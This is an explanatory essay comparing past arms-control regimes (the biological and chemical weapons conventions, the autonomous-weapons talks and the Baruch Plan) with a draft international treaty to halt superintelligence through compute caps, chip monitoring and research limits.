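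Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided, later said the conference had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock", CBW Events (2026) reported. At the group's August meeting, the chair said delegates had formally agreed 90.6 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group works by consensus, so agreement on these parts lapses if delegates cannot agree on the whole report. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members also still disagreed sharply about a government's right to refuse exports of biological materials and technology. The group's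 last session is due to open on December 7.

CBW Events nevertheless considers the convention fundamentally a success because biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people had feared, and says the ban played a major part in this. Biological weapons also act slowly, depend on the weather, and can infect the side that uses them, which probably helped limit their spread.

### A ban with inspectors

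Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological weapons because armies need them in bulk. A gas attack on troops takes tons of agent, and chemicals do not multiply, so a government that has destroyed its stock needs a factory to replace it.

Members of the chemical convention must declare their weapons, their former weapons plants and much of their chemical industry. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check these declarations. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years.

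Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents. Russia, which had the largest stock, finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapons in Kentucky on July 7, 2023, which completed the elimination of all declared stockpiles. Both countries missed the original 2007 deadline, but the agreement survived, partly because inspectors could confirm that the work was continuing.

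Inspections may also reduce suspicion. China declared a small, former offensive chemical weapons program in 1997, and by 2024 the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The United States alleged in 2003 that China had an advanced chemical weapons research program, but has since softened its claims. It remains concerned about China's biological activities. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the United States had accused the Chinese military of using AI in research on toxins with possible military uses. The contrast suggests that inspections helped, although China may be behaving differently in the two fields.

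The inspectors have been less successful against small or hidden stocks. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but it had not declared everything. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 killed more than 80 people, and in 2018 chlorine killed 43 in Douma. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for both, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. Bashar al-Assad, the president responsible, stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in 2024.

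Assassins have also used nerve agents. A nerve agent killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader at a Malaysian airport in 2017. In March 2018, a former Russian spy in England was poisoned with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents designed in the Soviet Union. Russia had finished destroying its declared stock about five months earlier. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reported that the US State Department said in 2022 that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to keep their commitments on chemical weapons. The United States later accused Russia of using a choking agent in Ukraine, which Russia denies.

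Lamberth and Scharre attribute the occasional use of chemical weapons to pariah states. That description doesn't fit Russia well, since it has been accused of using them and is a permanent member of the Security Council. Still, none of these attacks approached the scale of chemical warfare in the First World War or in the 1980s, when Iraq used gas against Iran for years.

### Do states give up only useless weapons?

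Lamberth and Scharre argue that limits on weapons succeed or fail depending on how desirable and feasible they are. A limit is desirable when a weapon's military value is low compared with its horror, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and danger to political stability. It is feasible when the rule is clear, few countries have to agree, and governments can follow the rule and check that others do. Governments banned chemical weapons even though nuclear weapons are more horrible. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works most often for weapons that "are not especially valuable".

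A stronger version of this claim is that states give up only weapons they consider useless. The American decision of 1969 supports it, and so does the Soviet program, because the Soviet government valued biological weapons and kept them after signing the ban. Modern armies also had less need of gas once their enemies had masks and protective suits, and the largest powers still had nuclear weapons. Egypt and North Korea have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Egypt has long linked joining to Israel's nuclear arsenal.

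The claim that governments gave up chemical weapons because they were useless goes too far. The United States resumed making them in 1987, and until 1991 it wanted to keep 2 percent of its stock until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the ban. Officials who thought the weapons useless are unlikely to have insisted on this. Syria had used sarin to terrible effect before it surrendered its declared arsenal, though it did so under threat and kept other chemicals hidden. The ban itself may have lowered the weapons' value, since armies that expect never to use gas stop training for it.

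A country considering a ban has to weigh what the weapon is worth to it against the harm from a rival having it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon is worth 10 points to its owner and does 15 points of harm to the rival. If both countries have it, each loses 5 points, so both would prefer a ban, which leaves each at zero. Under the ban, either country could still gain 10 points by cheating in secret.

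If the other side discovers the cheating and rearms, the cheat ends up at −5 instead. Let *v* be the weapon's value to its owner, *h* the harm from a rival's weapon, and *q* the chance of discovery. Cheating has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*v* + *q*(*v* − *h*), which simplifies to *v* − *qh*. It is unattractive only if

*q* > *v*/*h*

If the weapon is worth 10 to its owner and the harm is 15, the ban is attractive only if inspectors have more than a two-thirds chance of catching a cheat. If the weapon is worth only 2, a chance of about 13 percent is enough, and if it is worth nothing, no inspectors are needed. If its value exceeds the harm, even perfect inspectors cannot make the ban attractive.

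This explanation fits the history better than the claim about useless weapons. American officials thought biological weapons had almost no value and accepted a ban without inspections, whereas Soviet officials valued them more and faced little risk of discovery. Chemical weapons had some value to both sides, so a ban needed inspectors, and the stockpiles were bulky enough for inspectors to find. The model leaves out moral revulsion and any punishment beyond rearmament, both of which make cheating less attractive.

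### The same criteria applied to AI

AI's general usefulness need not rule out a ban. Chemistry and biology also have many uses, and the conventions left them legal by banning only hostile purposes. The same approach could work for some military uses of AI, or for its use in helping terrorists design a pathogen. It would not prevent loss of control, because a company that builds superintelligence to cure diseases could lose control of it just as a military laboratory could. A ban meant to prevent that would have to restrict a capability, or the resources needed to create it, whatever the developer's intentions. The nearest precedent is the chemical convention's one-ton limit, which also applies to peaceful laboratories.

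The expected value of AI is a more serious obstacle. Lamberth and Scharre observe that many armed forces consider it "game-changing" and may be reluctant to restrict it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and may give less weight to national interests. The commercial incentives also differ from those in chemistry. American chemical manufacturers supported the 1993 convention, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. They earned hardly any of their income from nerve gas, whereas more capable systems are the product that AI companies sell.

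In the model, superintelligence would be very valuable, and very harmful in a rival's hands. If the value and the harm are nearly equal, inspectors would have to catch almost every violation. The model also assumes that the other side can catch up after discovering the cheating, which may be impossible if the cheater already has superintelligence. The ban on chemical weapons has survived several hidden stockpiles because each attack, however terrible, did limited damage, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive one successful hidden project.

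Fear of losing control lowers what a government expects to gain from its own superintelligence, as it does under MAIM. But persuading one government is not enough. American officials decided in 1969 that biological weapons had little military use, and the Soviet Union built them anyway. Officials in every leading AI country would need to take the danger of losing control seriously, or inspectors would have to deter those who did not.

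Fujimoto and Benz are pessimistic about checking what an AI system can do. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable test can show whether an AI system will cause harm, and methods for examining how it works internally are still immature. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a government could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. They see more promise in controlling the chips and large computing centers used for training, which the main treaty proposals also target.

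Lamberth and Scharre's criteria are more favorable to a ban on superintelligence in two respects. A few countries dominate frontier AI and the supply of advanced chips, so an agreement could start with a small group. Governments also find it easier to give up a weapon before their armed forces depend on it. In 1995, for example, they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, and that ban has held.

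### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

The blinding-laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human control. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the member states had to decide whether to begin negotiating rules on such weapons.

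The convention's members agreed on November 21 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations immediately. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of those three could have blocked a stronger text.

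Lamberth and Scharre's account would predict this division. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the reluctant countries were those that have the technology. Many supporters of a binding ban would be renouncing weapons they do not have. The opponents expect autonomous weapons to be useful, and they would find it hard to check a rival's compliance, because a drone that needs a human operator can look exactly like one that does not.

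Delay also helps the opponents. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widely used. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the working group on biological weapons, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement in 2026.

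Lamberth and Scharre would care less than the campaigners do about whether the accord is legally binding, because they think legal status has had little effect on whether past limits succeeded. Countries broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, but have kept some informal understandings because they feared that rivals would respond in kind. On this view, the talks will achieve more by producing a clear rule that rivals can check, even a voluntary one, than by producing a binding rule that nobody can check.

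Campaigners want to avoid the consensus rule. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the American nonprofit, urged dissatisfied states to take the issue to another forum. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did this, and most countries joined their treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

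## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. Its fifteen articles would limit both the computing power used to train AI systems and the research that makes training more effective. The researchers call the numbers in the draft best guesses, which negotiators would have to revise.

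### The coalition and its limits

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Both powers would sit on an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. Other countries could join the agreement and might later gain seats on the Council. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and update the technical rules. In an emergency its director could change a limit alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

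The treaty's central rule is a compute cap, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free to proceed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden without a special exemption |
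| More than 10²³, as further training of a finished model | Forbidden |

The cap is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many operations as the cap would allow, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Many of those models are free to download, so no treaty could recall them, but the limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

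A second rule would require anyone who owns more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centers, to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, an undeclared cluster of this size could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴.

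### One training run under the rules

Suppose a medical software company in a member country wants to train a general language model on patient records, using 5 × 10²³ operations. Training on 1,000 H100s in a declared facility would take about six days.

Before training a model, the company sends the Technical Body its training code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations the training will take. Officials may examine the records under supervision but may not take copies away. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. One American and one Chinese inspector, both at the site, must then both approve the training in writing. During training, the officials can ask for saved copies of the model and can order a pause if its abilities or behavior worry them. After training, they may test the model to see whether the limits need to change.

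The next year the company wants a better model that needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the cap. It can apply for an exemption. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other work that the director considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. A system that only reads X-rays would have a better chance of an exemption than a general model that could also write software.

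One of the company's engineers then finds a way to get the same result with a tenth of the operations. The run would now fit under the cap, but the inspectors would still refuse it because the method is not on the approved list. The discovery might count as restricted research, and the engineer would have to report it through a secure channel and not publish it.

Much of today's AI industry could continue. People could go on using existing chatbots, and companies could keep their chips and buy new ones, as long as large clusters stayed in monitored buildings. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal if it did not make general systems more capable.

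### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, and smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Large clusters are much easier to find than small ones. Each H100 uses about 700 watts, so a data center with several hundred thousand of them draws as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters of about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. To find clusters that small, governments would need sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and sting operations.

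Under the timetable, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. An appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, but the treaty text requires members to find all clusters within 120 days. Unless negotiators changed this, a country acting in good faith could be in breach for most of the first two years, which would make real cheating harder to recognize.

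New chips would be easier to track. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own chip industry is the main exception.

Inspectors at a declared site would have to tell whether its chips were training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data center with slower cables could still answer users' questions but would be of little use for training. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared computations and compare the results. Reliable monitoring devices inside the chips were probably still two to five years away when Scher and colleagues wrote. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing,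 its owner would have to switch the chips off.

Members could also request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the request by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused member cannot block an inspection alone. The draft relies instead on the two powers' spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, who would receive asylum. A veto would arouse suspicion but would not reveal what was in the building, and the United States and China have the most to gain by cheating.

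### Restrictions on research

If the treaty only capped compute, developers would shift their efforts to algorithms, so the draft also restricts research on better methods for training general AI systems. The restrictions extend to research on spreading a training run over many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and new ways of making chips. Officials would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could pursue controlled research under monitoring, but members could not conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

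Verification would depend mostly on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview them, track their job changes and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. In the 1990s, an international center also paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

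A large secret program would probably leak, but a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI without attracting attention. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this.

Companies might also resist showing rivals their methods. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Companies would have a stronger reason to keep secrets from treaty inspectors, who would work for rival governments. But a trade secret about training better models would be worth less if nobody could legally use it.

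### Enforcement and the use of force

Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the equipment for making them. Members could buy chips and use them under supervision, which would give other countries a reason to join. If a state or company still tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

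After that, the draft authorizes "Protective Actions", which include hacking a project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centers. These are much the same measures as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". Collecting the chips in known places also makes them easier to destroy.

The treaty would change when states use force. Under MAIM, a government has to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival is close to superintelligence, whereas an undeclared cluster of 5,000 chips would violate the treaty whatever its owner was doing with it. A member that attacked would have to name its target publicly, give its reasons and state when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

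A clearer line should lead to fewer mistaken attacks, but a careless company could give a hostile government an excuse to attack, because the draft treats anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. The draft does require force to be necessary and proportionate. The legal basis for using force is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify action before anyone has attacked, but the article refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs".

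These rules would work best against small countries and private groups. If the United States or China caught the other cheating, the accused could block any finding by the Council. The accuser would then have to choose between accepting the violation and attacking a nuclear power, as it would under MAIM. Inspections might prevent that situation, but the treaty offers no new way to resolve it.

A member could leave on twelve months' notice, twice what the ABM Treaty required, but for a great power the conditions come close to removing the right to leave. Before leaving, a member would have to disable or hand over its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

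### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

A fixed cap on computing operations restricts developers less as algorithms become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a system that needs 36 times the permitted compute when the cap is set would fit under it two years later. Scher and colleagues used an earlier estimate of threefold a year, which gives a factor of nine.

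To keep up with sixfold annual progress, the Technical Body would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² operations within two years. The limit on undeclared chips would have to fall in the same proportion, from 16 H100s to less than half of one. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would soon need to check private homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

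The calculation probably overstates how much algorithmic improvements would help under a low cap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone limited to 10²⁴ operations would get only part of the benefit that frontier companies measure.

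Even so, recent evidence makes the problem look more urgent. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates of the number of operations had typically been higher.

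In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) considered this very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another commenter replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the models and that the strongest may have used more. This commenter thought the compute needed to reach the dangerous abilities was what mattered. A third commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected, so a pause could not last as long.

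By Scher and colleagues' figures, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 H100s for about four months, and they think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of that size. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, 1,000 H100s could produce an equivalent model in the same time, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would find a cluster that small. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the tenfold gain would take about fifteen months.

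The treaty limits research to slow algorithmic progress, and the table shows how much slower that progress would have to be. A hundredfold gain in efficiency matters because it would bring a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train within the cap of 10²⁴.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Total gain after two years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 36 times | 2.6 years |
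| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times (invented) | 2.3 times | 11 years |
| 1.1 times (invented) | 1.2 times | 48 years |

Even if inspectors cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, which would be a remarkable achievement, the cap would last only about eleven years unless it was lowered. A halt of several decades would require research to stop almost completely or the limits to keep falling. Some gains also come in sudden jumps rather than at the average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

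Controls on chips should themselves slow research, because scientists need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a treaty cut research compute by 90 percent, progress would fall to about 35 percent of its former speed, and researchers would need 6.6 times as much labor to restore it. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The compute cap and the research limits therefore support each other, because scientists who evaded the research limits would still lack large clusters for their experiments.

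AI systems can now supply some of that extra labor, which undermines one of the draft's assumptions. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on training because existing systems could not obviously do much to advance AI research. By November 2026, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR findings reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half because Anthropic was also adding research compute.

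By either figure, a treaty signed now would leave models in use that can speed up the research it forbids. Inspectors would have to check what those models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a training run. They foresaw that delaying a treaty would create this problem.

### How the halt would end

Critics of a halt can object that there is no practical way to end it. The draft treaty has unlimited duration, and the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it are demanding. They include several years of success in solving alignment problems, which concern making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and perhaps a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Scientists rarely reach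 such agreement about something nobody has built, and the research limits would keep them from studying systems more capable than today's.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long alignment will take. A five-year pause might expire too soon, whereas leaders could end a longer halt early if alignment research went well. Members would review the agreement every three years. The draft also allows exemptions for safety evaluations, though it doesn't say how far these could go beyond existing systems.

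A short pause would be enough if AI systems did most of the alignment research, as some people expect, but Scher and colleagues do not want to depend on this. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or might be misaligned, and building stronger ones to help would bring back the danger the halt was meant to avoid.

Finke studies relaxation conditions, which are events or findings that would allow members to raise the compute cap in steps. He thinks a good condition should track the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. It should also be clear to members when it has been met, leave them enough freedom to accept it, and have some precedent in earlier treaties.

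A fixed term is the easiest condition to check for ending the treaty. But reaching the end date is not evidence that AI has become safer, and companies that expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last year preparing to race.

Expert consensus would be a more direct way to judge whether the agreement was still needed. Members could ask a council of scientists to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and end the agreement if it no longer reduced that chance much. But a government might not accept the council's conclusion if it cared more about unemployment than the council did or was willing to take more risk. Finke expects that some governments would refuse to join if scientists could overrule them.

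Finke considers progress in preparedness the most accurate condition for raising the cap. It covers safety research and also society's ability to withstand cyberattacks, job losses and other shocks, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one example Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the system's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

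Because no condition is ready, Finke recommends giving members time to write one. The halt would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could leave on four months' notice, which is about how long one company took to build a frontier data center. This would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up.

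Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues until both the United States and China agree to relax it, so either could prolong it for its own advantage. Under Finke's plan, by contrast, the halt ends unless the members agree to continue it. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone should prefer MIRI's rule, because a halt that lasts too long can still be ended later, while extinction can't be undone. But a government that is less certain may refuse to sign an agreement it can't leave. If both powers would join a treaty with an expiry date but neither would accept a permanent one, the treaty that expires would reduce the risk more.

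### Surveillance and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of the system. Officials would track researchers, oversee large data centers and read the data behind many training runs. A government could use the same powers against journalists or political opponents. They argue that an unregulated race is more dangerous to freedom, since one to ten people might control a superintelligence. Narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries could limit abuse.

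That reply works only if someone can control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely with present methods. If nobody can, only the danger of extinction can justify the surveillance. A reader who doubts both dangers will see little benefit in a permanent inspectorate.

Lost benefits are harder to measure. Existing models would stay in use, and specialized systems could improve, but the world would give up whatever more capable general systems might have done for medicine or science. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far above what governments accept in other fields, such as nuclear power. But comparing costs and benefits also requires knowing how much the treaty would reduce that chance. If, for illustration, the treaty had an even chance of holding and removed the danger whenever it held, a 10 percent risk would fall to 5 percent.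 That reduction would still justify a very large sacrifice, but there would be no such justification if the treaty merely moved the research into secret military laboratories.

Another suggestion is to keep developing AI and build defenses against it, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues expect some threats, possibly including new biological weapons, to be much cheaper to create than to stop. Even where defenses eventually work, attackers may have the advantage for several years first.

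### The wider campaign for a ban

MIRI's draft is one of several calls for prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a short statement that tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that this can happen safely. The statement contains no compute cap or enforcement plan, so people with very different plans could sign it. It also makes public support a condition, which MIRI's list does not.

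The institute asked for less in March 2023, when its open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. One of its founders, Anthony Aguirre, now goes further than MIRI. Finke cites him among those who would never develop AI beyond certain levels of capability, and such a ban would not need a plan for lifting it.

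ControlAI, the campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, proposed a 20-year ban on superintelligence in *A Narrow Path* (2024) to give governments time to build institutions that could manage it. Miotti also helped write a 2023 proposal for a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues treat a joint project of that kind, when meant to avoid a race, as an alternative to their plan, although a monitored project could also be one of the conditions for ending the halt they propose.

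These campaigners agree that nobody should build superintelligence soon. They disagree about whether the ban should last for a set term, until scientists and the public are satisfied, or permanently. MIRI is unusual in asking governments to restrict ordinary-sized training runs and published research now. Agreeing to that is much harder than signing a statement against a technology that does not yet exist.

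### The consent of the great powers

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their treaty. Under it, the United States would give up its lead, and both countries would let a rival's inspectors into valuable data centers. The draft offers less intrusive checks for military and intelligence sites, which would make the treaty easier to sign but weaken monitoring where a secret project is most likely.

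Taiwan is another obstacle because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear technology. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

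They also outline a gradual path. The two governments would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Next, they would tell each other about large training runs. They would negotiate the cap only after that, while jointly testing inspection methods. MIRI argues that political support often seems impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it.

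A crisis might persuade governments to sign, but it could come too late for this treaty to work. If algorithms keep improving at roughly the present rate, dangerous training runs will need fewer chips each year, and smaller clusters are harder for inspectors to detect.

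## One international developer: from the Baruch Plan to AI

A treaty like MIRI's would stop everyone from developing superintelligence. An international monopoly would allow a single, jointly controlled body to develop it, but no one else. The United States proposed such a monopoly for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb, and some researchers have since proposed one for advanced AI.

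### An authority that owned the uranium

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, a public power official. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three business executives. In March the group finished what historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

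The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but unanimously gave up on it. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a lawful plant was really for. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would check individual workers as well as instruments and accounts. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want the job. They also thought an agency without its own research would fall behind the people it was supposed to check.

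Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, enrich uranium, make plutonium, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still operate research reactors and, eventually, power stations with fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants expected to "denature" this fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about AI, points out that this is technically impossible. Some of the work the consultants left to national governments was therefore more dangerous than they believed.

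Ownership would make inspection easier. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its owner intended, so inspectors would only have to find it. MIRI's draft treaty applies the same reasoning to undeclared clusters of chips. In 1946 the method depended on the fact that nobody could start a chain reaction without uranium. Barnard and colleagues remarked that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

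The plan also allowed for the possibility that a government would seize the plants on its own soil. The Authority could not defend its plants and stockpiles against the armies of the countries where they stood, so it would spread them among many countries. A seizure would alert the other governments, which would have similar plants to fall back on, so the end of the monopoly would leave a rough balance of power.

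### Punishment without a veto

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, turned the report into an official American proposal. He left more of the mining to private industry and emphasized punishment much more. A history from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original plan as relying on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punitive action.

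Baruch presented his version on June 14, 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He wanted swift and certain penalties for any country that illegally held a bomb or bomb material, seized the Authority's property, obstructed its work, or ran dangerous projects without a license. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto in such cases. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

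The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority its remaining know-how only after the system of control was working and the penalties were in place. Before that, the Authority would survey the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process and lose little by it. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

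Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would thus have disarmed before anyone knew whether outsiders could detect a secret Soviet program.

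In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Soviet diplomats later offered to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time, according to a 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Baruch was to blame. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and he made the veto his main issue even though critics told him it hardly mattered. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other members would be free to respond however they chose, including by war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

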